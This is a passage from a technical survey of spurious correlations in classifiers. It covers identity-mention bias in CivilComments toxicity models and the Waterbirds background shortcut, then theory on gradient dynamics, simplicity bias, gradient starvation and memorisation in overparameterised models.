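$$\frac{P(\text{non-toxic}\mid\text{Black})}{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{Black})}=\frac{3335}{1537}\approx 2.2,\qquad \frac{P(\text{non-toxic}\mid\text{Christian})}{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{Christian})}=\frac{12101}{1260}\approx 9.6.$$

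Suppose a somewhat hostile sentence has wording that is five times as likely in a toxic comment as in a harmless one. A classifier that aims for the highest average accuracy should flag the sentence if it mentions Black people, because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by only 2.2 to 1 in that group. It should let the sentence pass if it mentions Christians, because the ratio there is 9.6 to 1. ERM therefore favors classifiers that use the mention in this way.

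### Missed toxic comments and flagged harmless ones

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on these data with ERM. Over five training runs, average test accuracy was 92.2%, and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The average is less impressive than it sounds because most comments are non-toxic. A classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would score 92.0% on the full 1.8 million comments, though probably less on the WILDS version, where more comments mention identities.

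On CivilComments, the lowest ERM accuracies are on toxic comments. Koh and colleagues single out toxic comments that mention other religions, of which the model recognised only 57.4%. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT by ERM, the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, with 59.0% accuracy. Researchers usually introduce the dataset with a different kind of error, in which a classifier flags a harmless comment because it mentions a minority. If the models simply took any identity mention as a sign of toxicity, they should have done well on toxic comments that mention Christians or other religions.

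A simpler explanation is that toxic comments are rare, so a model trained to minimise average loss labels a comment toxic only when the evidence is strong. Koh and colleagues tested this by training the model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using the identity annotations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%. Methods that also took mentions of Black people into account did not clearly improve worst-group accuracy further, reaching between 65.6% and 70.0%.

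The rarity of toxic comments therefore accounts for at least 13 points of the worst-group error under ERM. A method that raises worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56% to 69% may only be correcting the imbalance between the two labels. To show that a method reduces reliance on identity mentions, researchers need to compare it with a model trained on balanced labels.

Balancing the labels does not remove the differences between identities. Koh and colleagues give a full breakdown for a model they trained with group DRO on two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments. Its overall results nearly match those of the model trained on equal numbers of each. The rows below are ordered from the identity with the highest share of toxic comments to the lowest.

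| Identity mentioned | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |

This model wrongly flagged 27.8% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people but only 7.4% of those that mention Christians. Identities with a larger share of toxic comments had lower accuracy on non-toxic ones. The only two identities out of order are "male" and "other religions", whose shares differ by about half a percentage point. On toxic comments the pattern is weaker and reversed, with accuracy highest for comments that mention Black people and lowest for those that mention Christians.

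Balancing the labels leaves this pattern in place. Training on a larger share of toxic comments lowers the evidence required to classify a comment as toxic by the same factor for every identity, so the odds for comments that mention Christians remain 4.4 times those for comments that mention Black people (9.6 / 2.2).

The table is consistent with the model treating the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity, but doesn't prove it. Harmless comments about race may be angrier than harmless comments about Christianity, and so closer to the line between toxic and non-toxic. A classifier that judged only tone and ignored identity terms would then also flag more of them. Koh and colleagues raise a similar concern, that comments about some groups may be harder for any model to classify. One could check this by training a separate model on each identity, but fewer than 4% of the training comments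 mention Black people, too few to train a good model.

How the groups compare also depends on the measure. Based on the two tables, the classifier would flag about 2,150 of the test comments that mention Black people, and 43% of those flags would be wrong. It would flag about 1,770 that mention Christians, and 51% of those flags would be wrong. A harmless comment that mentions Black people is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one that mentions Christians, yet a moderator who looks only at flagged comments would find a slightly higher share of mistakes among those that mention Christians. Worst-group accuracy is based on the error rate that writers face. It also gives a wrongly flagged comment the same weight as a missed insult, although a website might care much more about one than the other.

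### Editing the mention out of a comment

Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a classifier uses the mention itself, with the same rewriting method that they applied to sentence pairs.

They first had GPT-4o, a large language model, look for superficial patterns in training comments, without showing it the labels. It wrote each pattern as a short program that checks whether a comment contains, for example, one of a list of religious words. They then used statistical tests and removed duplicates to narrow 1,695 candidates to ten patterns that correlated with toxicity. Six contained identity terms that together covered every WILDS identity except male and female. A seventh was about social issues such as racism and sexism. The other three were insults, interjections and frequent use of the word "you".

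GPT-4o then rewrote comments to remove a pattern with as few changes as possible. It could not replace a listed word with a synonym. The program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the comment still fit its label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback.

The table shows the average fall in the predicted probability that a comment was toxic, for one training run of BERT. Other BERT runs and RoBERTa gave similar results.

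| Pattern removed | Fall in predicted toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Sexual-orientation terms | 49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

The falls for identity terms are large, but they are not due to those terms alone, because GPT-4o removed patterns together when a comment contained several of the ten. For example, the invented comment "You Muslims are all idiots" would lose both its religious term and its insult, and the whole fall would count towards each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each figure as an upper bound on the pattern's own contribution. Even an edit that targets only one pattern changes something else in the comment.

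They also ran a stricter test on BERT, in which GPT-4o removed one pattern and left the others in place. A pattern counted as used by the model if removing it caused a statistically significant average fall of more than three points. All of the ten patterns except interjections met this standard, including every pattern with identity terms. Mentioning a group therefore affects the prediction on its own, but the effect could be anywhere between a few points and the 40 to 50 in the table.

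The edits are also better evidence about toxic comments than about harmless ones. A probability can't fall by 49 points unless it starts at 49% or higher, so the comments in this test must have had high toxicity scores on average before the edits. The results show that the classifier gives such comments much lower scores when the identity terms and the patterns around them are removed, but not how much the word "gay" adds to the score of a friendly comment. The template sentences test that more directly, although on older models and much simpler text.

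The figures also depend on whether the edited comments were still as toxic as the originals. A human reviewer checked 50 edited comments and found that 49 still deserved their label. But comments are labeled only as toxic or not toxic, so if an edit turned a vicious comment into a merely rude one, both versions would count as toxic, and a lower score for the second would be reasonable.

This could explain an odd contrast with film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same method to classifiers that detect whether a review is positive or negative. Removing words such as "terrible" or "excellent" while keeping the review's sentiment changed the prediction by less than one point on average. They had expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the label records. Insults express toxicity in the same way, yet removing them had the largest effect of all. Either the toxicity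 classifiers depend on particular words much more than the sentiment classifiers do, or removing a comment's insults often makes it less toxic.

### Disagreement about what is toxic

Each CivilComments label records the majority judgment of about ten raters. Suppose that 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. A random panel of ten would have a non-toxic majority about one time in six and would split evenly about one time in five. No classifier can reliably predict the label of such a comment, and the published accuracies don't separate errors on these comments from clear mistakes.

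The labels also depend on who the raters are. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) formed three pools of raters in the United States based on how the raters described their own identity. All three pools judged the same comments, many of which mentioned those identities. The raters' identity made a statistically significant, though not necessarily large, difference to how they labeled identity-related comments. Because a classifier learns the judgements of the people who labeled its training data, Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate model on each pool's labels and compared the models' scores.

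Of the identities in the benchmark, Black has the lowest accuracy on non-toxic comments and the highest on toxic ones. Random disagreement among raters may well add to the errors, but it can't by itself explain this pattern. If raters merely disagreed more about comments on race, a model should do worse on both toxic and non-toxic comments, whereas a consistent tendency among raters could shift the errors in one direction.

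A consistent tendency among raters is harder to detect. Borkan and colleagues list raters' biases as one possible source of bias in toxicity models, along with who uses a forum and how researchers select comments for labeling. If raters often called harmless comments about gay people toxic, a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. Its mistakes would match the test labels and be counted as correct, so group accuracy would make the model look better than it is. The three mislabeled songbird species in Waterbirds have a similar effect, but those labels can be corrected with a field guide.

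How spurious the correlation is depends partly on whether it holds on other sites. Comments with the word "heterosexual" were slightly less likely to be toxic than the average comment on Wikipedia's talk pages, while comments that mention heterosexual people on Civil Comments were almost three times as likely to be toxic as the average there. The implied toxic share of comments with the word "black" was about 11% on Wikipedia, close to the average, while 31.5% of the WILDS test comments that mention Black people are toxic. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia figures are based on words and the Civil Comments figures on mentions that raters recognised. Still, differences this large suggest that the link depends heavily on the forum and its topics, and that a model that learned it on one site would make different mistakes on another.

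However, part of the link between mentioning a group and toxicity is relevant to the task. A comment that attacks Muslims has to refer to them, so the mention is part of what makes it toxic. Removing the group from "Muslims should not be allowed to vote" changes what the comment says. A classifier therefore needs to learn how the rest of the sentence relates to the mention. The original data also include separate annotations for insults, threats and attacks on an identity, which indicate why raters found a comment toxic. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on the identity-attack annotations could help a model distinguish attacks on a group from ordinary references to it.

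Insults are closer still to the core feature, because the raters' definition of toxicity includes rudeness and calling someone an idiot is rude. But Ravuru and Srivastava's method selects insults as a spurious pattern, because it looks for any superficial pattern that correlates with the label. The cue sometimes fails, as in "He called me an idiot and I left", where the writer reports an insult instead of making one. A classifier that flags this sentence has taken a shortcut, though flagging comments for insults will be right far more often than flagging them for mentioning Black people.

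## Why training picks up the easier cue first

After one epoch on Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 classified birds mostly by the background, and it seems to have used the bird more only with further training. One explanation is the way gradient descent updates weights. It changes each weight in proportion to how much the change lowers the loss, so a strong feature that usually agrees with the label gains influence quickly. This happens even in a model with only two features.

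### The first step of training

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the spurious attribute $a$ also be +1 or −1, with $a=y$ in a share $p$ of the examples. The model receives the input

$$x=(b_c\,y,\; b_s\,a),$$

where $b_c$ and $b_s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features. In Waterbirds, a large $b_s$ would mean that land and water backgrounds look very different to the network, and a small $b_c$ that waterbirds and landbirds look rather alike.

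Logistic regression computes a score $f=w_c b_c y+w_s b_s a$ and predicts its sign. The product $yf$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$-\sigma(-yf)\,y\,x,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-yf)$ determines how strongly an example pulls on the weights. It is close to 1 for an example that the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one that it gets confidently right. With all weights at zero, it is ½ for every example. The average of $ya$ is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so a first step of size $\eta$ gives

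$$w_c=\frac{\eta}{2}\,b_c,\qquad w_s=\frac{\eta}{2}\,b_s(2p-1).$$

The margins after this step are

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\big[b_c^2+b_s^2(2p-1)\big]\ \text{(majority)},\qquad \frac{\eta}{2}\big[b_c^2-b_s^2(2p-1)\big]\ \text{(minority)}.$$

The strengths appear squared because they count twice, first in the size of the weight change and again when the weight multiplies the input. The first step puts minority examples on the wrong side whenever

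$$b_s^2(2p-1)>b_c^2.$$

At $p=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, this becomes $0.9\,b_s^2>b_c^2$. The spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature.

| Strength of the spurious feature ($b_s/b_c$) | Majority margin (in units of $\eta b_c^2/2$) | Minority margin (same units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 2.0 | 4.6 | −2.6 |

If the model had a constant term, the first training step on Waterbirds would also shift its predictions towards "landbird", the more common label, which would further lower the margins of waterbirds on land.

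Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive the same condition in different notation, $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$, where $\alpha$ is the majority share. Their theorem covers very wide networks, which they describe with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. They assume that this kernel has the form $\beta^c yy'+\beta^s aa'$. For logistic regression the kernel is the product of the two inputs, $b_c^2\,yy'+b_s^2\,aa'$, so their $\beta$ corresponds to the squared strength $b^2$. They prove that when the condition holds, the expected margin early in training is positive for majority examples and negative for minority examples.

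The paper doesn't specify the strengths, so the condition can't be checked directly on real images. But it does track a ResNet-50 training on Waterbirds, recording the network's average output for landbirds on land every few epochs. The output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird alone. This supports the theory on the dataset itself, although neither a cut-out bird nor an empty background looks like the images the network trained on.

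CivilComments fits this explanation less well. Suppose a linear model has a feature that is 1 if a comment mentions Black people and 0 otherwise, and starts by giving every comment a 50% chance of being toxic. Only about 31.5% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, so the first training step gives the feature a negative weight, which treats a mention as evidence against toxicity. The weight becomes positive only after the model's constant term has adjusted to how rare toxic comments are overall, so in this simplified case the identity mention is not the first thing the model learns.

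### Why the shortcut fades so slowly

The two-feature model has no noise, and the core feature is always right. On such data, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the classifier with the widest margin. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$w_c b_c+w_s b_s\ge 1,\qquad w_c b_c-w_s b_s\ge 1.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_c b_c\ge 1$. Setting $w_s=0$ meets both conditions with the smallest possible weights, so the widest-margin classifier does not use the attribute. This holds for any $p$ below 1. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start by asking why real classifiers keep using the shortcut when the simplest version of the problem has a solution without it.

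Part of the answer is that training takes extremely long to get there. Write $u=w_c b_c$ for the contribution of the core feature to the margin and $v=w_s b_s$ for that of the spurious feature. The calculation is easiest with the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$, which behaves like the logistic loss once the margins are large. The spurious contribution grows until the pulls of the majority and the minority balance:

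$$p\,e^{-(u+v)}=(1-p)\,e^{-(u-v)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p=0.95$ this limit is 1.47. The spurious contribution does not shrink later in training. The core contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time, so the shortcut weakens only relative to the core contribution.

A new minority image may show only a fraction of the usual core evidence, perhaps because the bird has turned its head away. The model classifies it correctly only if that fraction is larger than $v/u$. To lower this ratio from one fifth to one tenth, $u$ must rise from 7.4 to 14.7, which takes roughly 1,600 times as long.

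Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. For a broader class of tasks, they prove that the ratio after time $t$ lies between constant multiples of

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

Both expressions are zero when $p=0.5$ and grow as the correlation gets stronger.

One experiment tested whether repeating training images makes neural networks rely more on a spurious feature. The first dataset contained two copies of a set of images, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. The second dataset repeated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Repeating images adds no new points for a classifier to separate, so the widest-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the second dataset still relied more on the spurious feature than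 networks trained on the first, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

### Why few minority examples favour the shortcut

Nagarajan and colleagues identify a second cause, geometric skew, that would remain even if training ran forever. They observe that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples with a fixed margin. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger datasets contain more rare and difficult examples. A small minority group contains few of these, so modest weights on the core feature can separate it.

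The widest-margin classifier keeps its weights small, so it takes advantage of this difference. It uses the spurious feature to help with the many majority examples, and puts only as much weight on the core feature as the few minority examples require. Let $\rho$ be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority examples by core features alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the spurious feature takes the values ±1, its weight satisfies

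$$1-2\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

For example, if $\rho=0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. As $\rho$ approaches 1, its upper limit approaches zero and the classifier stops relying on the shortcut. When the weight is close to 1, flipping the attribute changes a margin of 1 to about −1, so the prediction is wrong.

Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits by training a widest-margin classifier to separate the first five digits from the other five. They added a spurious feature and reversed its correlation at test time. Test accuracy was lower when the correlation in training was stronger. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, they added coloured lines whose colour matched the class only in training, and a ResNet lost roughly 10% or more of its accuracy when the correlation changed.

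Waterbirds has only 240 minority images among 4,795, so geometric skew is a plausible cause of reliance on the background. Confirming this would require measuring $\rho$ for the features of a real network. The theorem assumes that the core feature determines the label and that, within each label, the attribute is independent of the core feature. Waterbirds roughly meets both assumptions, apart from its mislabeled species. CivilComments violates the first because raters disagree about what is toxic, and the second because an attack on Muslims has to refer to Muslims. The theorem therefore applies to identity mentions only by analogy.

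### Simplicity bias

In the two-feature model, the core feature is as simple as the spurious one, but recognising a bird is much harder than checking the sign of a number. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests which features networks rely on when the features predict the label equally well but differ in complexity. It defines a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. A linear feature needs only one, since one class lies above zero and the other below. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

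The main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 more complex 5-slab features, each enough for perfect accuracy on its own. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the features across examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. The networks could learn the 5-slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing from the data. Even a network trained on data with 249 5-slab features used only the linear one.

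Shah and colleagues repeated the test using images with a handwritten digit above a vehicle. One class paired 0s with cars and the other paired 1s with trucks. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, used only the digits. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only cue.

The researchers also made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. The linear feature carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could reach at most 95% accuracy, while a rule based on any 7-slab feature could still reach 100%. Six networks of different sizes reached only 94.0% to 94.9% on test data, and their accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. Simplicity bias had therefore lowered their ordinary accuracy by about five points, even after an extensive search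 over training settings.

The background rule on Waterbirds is also 95% accurate, but the remaining 5% of examples differ. The simple feature in the synthetic data is uninformative on those examples, whereas the background in Waterbirds indicates the wrong class. The minority images in Waterbirds therefore provide a stronger training signal against the simple rule. The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds used the bird to some extent, perhaps because pretraining had already given it features for birds, so its bias was less extreme than that of the networks trained on the synthetic data.

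Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious features are simple. This is plausible for Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are much simpler than the birds. The prediction is less clear for CivilComments. A word like "Muslim" is a simple cue, while deciding whether a sentence attacks Muslims requires relating several words. But an insult such as "idiot" is also a simple cue, and is much closer to what the raters were asked to judge.

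*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains why so much of the evidence comes from artificial combinations of images. There is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers build datasets in which they can tell the features apart. The lack of a definition also makes it difficult to say how much simpler a forest background is than a bird such as a puffin.

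### Predictivity, availability and the amount of data

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that determine which feature a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the two-feature model, $2p-1$ measures the spurious feature's predictivity and $b_s^2$ measures its availability. The first training step depends on their product.

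Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could independently vary a feature's predictivity (how reliably it predicts the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They found that a network may prefer the less predictive of two features because it is more available. They also proved that this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, but not in a linear network. The two-feature model is linear, and its widest-margin solution likewise ignores the attribute, however strong it is.

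They also report that standard vision networks, trained on more natural images, relied on non-core features more than the statistics of the data justified. On Waterbirds, even the classifier with the best average accuracy would use the background to some extent, and any reliance beyond that comes from the network and its training. These results are for images, and it is an open question whether text classifiers also rely on identity mentions more than the data justifies.

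Availability is difficult to measure separately from predictivity in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the label. The paper also applied its measure to 500 Waterbirds training images, using two versions of the shortcut label. The network learned one version faster than the true label and the other more slowly, and the measure could not detect the slower one. The large majority of landbirds had become another shortcut, which complicated the comparison.

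A trade-off between simplicity and accuracy should also depend on the size of the dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the training labels. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions:

$$\text{total cost}=L(\text{rule})+N\times(\text{average bits per label, given the rule}).$$

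The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples $N$. A simple shortcut therefore gives the lowest total on a small dataset, while a more complex but more accurate rule does so on a large one.

In the Waterbirds training set, for example, someone who knows the background of every image needs about 1,170 more bits to specify all 4,795 labels, given the group sizes. A rule that identified every bird correctly would save those bits, so it would be worthwhile only if its description was at most 1,170 bits longer than that of the background rule, or about 26 bits for each of the roughly 45 waterbird species. Ten times as many images in the same proportions would raise the limit to 11,700 bits. Pretraining should also help, as Marty and colleagues suggest, because a network that already has features for birds needs fewer additional bits to describe the bird rule.

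Experiments tested the theory by training small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour matched the label in 75% of the images. The networks used colour when they had few training images and switched to shape when they had more. In another experiment, 15% of the digits had wrong labels, and a column of pixels contained a complicated code that, together with the colour, helped predict the label. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the code. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

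The agreement is impressive, but the prediction is less independent than it may seem, because the researchers estimated each rule's complexity by training networks on each feature separately and measuring how quickly they learned it. The theory then predicted which feature would dominate when both were present. The theory also assumes that competing rules use separate features, whereas real networks mix them.

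If the theory carries over, collecting more images should weaken the background shortcut in Waterbirds, because the bird is the more accurate cue. More comments may not have the same effect in CivilComments. When a comment's wording doesn't settle how raters will judge it, the mention of a group can still improve the prediction, even for a network trained on unlimited data. Nobody has tested either prediction in these experiments.

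### Gradient starvation

The factor $\sigma(-yf)$ in the gradient suggests another way an early shortcut can hold back the core feature. Once the model can classify an image correctly and with high confidence from the background alone, this factor is small, so the image contributes little to the gradient for any of the weights, including those for the bird. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, because frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones.

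Suppose a model trained on Waterbirds has learned only the background, with a margin of 2.94 on majority images and −2.94 on minority images. The gradient factor, which starts at 0.5 for every image, is now 0.05 for each majority image and 0.95 for each minority image. The combined gradient towards the core feature has fallen to 19% of its initial value, and half of it comes from the 5% of images in the minority groups.

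Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Gradient Starvation* with points on a plane. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two nearly identical arrangements of two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift made the classes separable by a straight line, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer didn't make it learn the curved boundary, nor did several kinds of regularisation or a different optimiser.

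In the separable arrangement, the horizontal coordinate classified every point correctly, so no example pushed the network to learn anything else. Waterbirds has 240 images that the background rule gets wrong, and CivilComments has many thousands of harmless comments that mention minorities, so starvation can only be partial on these datasets. The network may still learn little about birds in general from the remaining gradient, because a large network can also memorise individual images.

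### A proof for a harder core feature

Most of the theory above concerns linear models or networks that behave like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that learns its own features. The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature and matches the label except in a minority share $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

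The weights for the spurious feature provably grow exponentially from the start, until the network's predictions depend on it entirely. The weights for the XOR rule also grow but from a much smaller base. In the next phase, confident predictions on the majority shrink the gradients and suppress the XOR rule further. By the end of the analysed period, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority ones. Without the spurious feature, the network would have learned XOR from a similar amount of data.

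The full proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed share, as in Waterbirds, the proof covers only the first phase. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority share, the network learned XOR later. Some of its units then computed XOR and others computed the shortcut, which never fully disappeared.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single unit, in which the weight for the XOR rule grows at a rate of

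$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

after the shortcut has settled. The rate is 0.28 for a minority share of 5% and 0.09 for a share of 1%, so the core feature would take about three times as long to catch up with the rarer minority. This is an approximation and not part of the main theorem.

Recognising an attack on a group in CivilComments resembles XOR because the network has to combine several words, while a mention of the group alone is a simple cue. Recognising a bird also requires combining many parts of an image. But the proof assumes that the network starts from small random weights and sees new examples at every step. The networks in the Waterbirds and CivilComments experiments started from pretrained weights and saw the same examples repeatedly, so the theorem doesn't establish what they learned first.

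### When a stronger imbalance helps

If an early shortcut weakens the gradient from majority examples, minority examples should eventually provide most of the remaining signal. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where this seemed to help. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 had an odd or even sum. The shortcut of checking only the largest number gave the right answer for a share $r$ of the training lists.

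The table shows how many of 30 training runs reached 100% accuracy on lists where the shortcut was always wrong. An attention head is a part of a transformer that passes information between positions in the input.

| Network | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 layers, 1 attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

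The smallest network did worse with more imbalance, as one would expect, but both larger ones did better. Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement to shortcut saturation. Once the two-layer networks had learned the shortcut, they had almost no loss left on the majority, so the minority dominated the gradient. In the network with two heads at $r=0.9$, the minority's gradient averaged about 17 times the size of the majority's by the end of training. These measurements fit the explanation, but the researchers did not intervene on the gradients to test it.

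At $r=0.5$, the larger networks failed because they did not learn the sum rule at all, not because they relied on the shortcut. The largest number is right only half the time at this setting, so it gives no useful information. On an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the network with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs even at $r=0.5$. Imbalance may therefore have helped the networks start learning a very difficult rule, rather than protected them against a shortcut.

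The success was also often temporary. A run counted as a success if it reached 100% at any of the regular checks, even if it later got worse. With a stronger weight penalty, 21 of 30 runs of the largest network succeeded at $r=0.9$, but 15 of them then fell back to near-shortcut performance. On a related task, finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, a one-layer network outperformed every two-layer network.

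This is no reason to make Waterbirds or CivilComments more imbalanced, because networks can learn to recognise birds without a background shortcut and insults without relying on identity mentions. The experiment shows that learning can continue after a shortcut saturates, because the remaining errors can still push a network towards the core feature. In Waterbirds, though, the network can also remove its errors on the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land by memorising them.

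## Why a model that fits every training example still fails: memorisation and model size

A network can learn to classify a training photograph of a puffin in a forest by learning what puffins look like, or by memorising details of that one photograph, such as an unusual branch. Memorising those details doesn't help it classify the next puffin in a forest. The ResNet-50 in the original Waterbirds experiments classified all of its minority training images correctly but only 60% of new waterbirds on land, so it probably memorised many of those training images.

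An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example, so it can memorise the examples that a shortcut gets wrong. Larger models could therefore do worse on minority groups. In experiments, they did so with one training method but not with others.

### Larger models on a reweighted loss

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of increasing size on Waterbirds and on the hair-colour task in CelebA. They used a reweighted loss instead of ERM, dividing each example's loss by its group's share $\hat p_g$ of the training set:

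$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

All four groups then count equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land gets 62 times the weight of one landbird on land.

For CelebA, the researchers varied the width of a ten-layer ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, multiplied its features by a random matrix, set negative results to zero, and trained only a logistic regression on the output. The size of this model is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000.

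| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide enough to fit all training examples | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, but models too small to fit the training set had the lowest worst-group error. The large models fit every training example in both datasets, yet did worst on the smallest group in each, blond men and waterbirds on land.

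With ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. The large Waterbirds models therefore did about as badly with reweighting as without it. The main effect of size there was to cancel the benefit of reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit the data, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size. Increasing model size was harmful only when the data contained a shortcut that was both common and informative.

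### The cost of memorising an exception

To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model with three kinds of input:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\right).$$

The core feature is a noisy copy of the label $y$, and the spurious feature is a less noisy copy of the attribute $a$. The other $N$ numbers are random and carry no information about $y$ or $a$. They stand for everything else that makes one photograph different from another.

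When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles, which makes memorisation possible. Adding $\alpha$ times one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score by about $\alpha\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and barely affects any other score. It also adds about $\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm of the weights. Raising one example's margin by $s$ therefore costs

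$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

As in the two-feature model of the previous section, long training leads to the widest-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If an example's margin would otherwise fall below 1, the classifier has to make up the difference by memorising that example.

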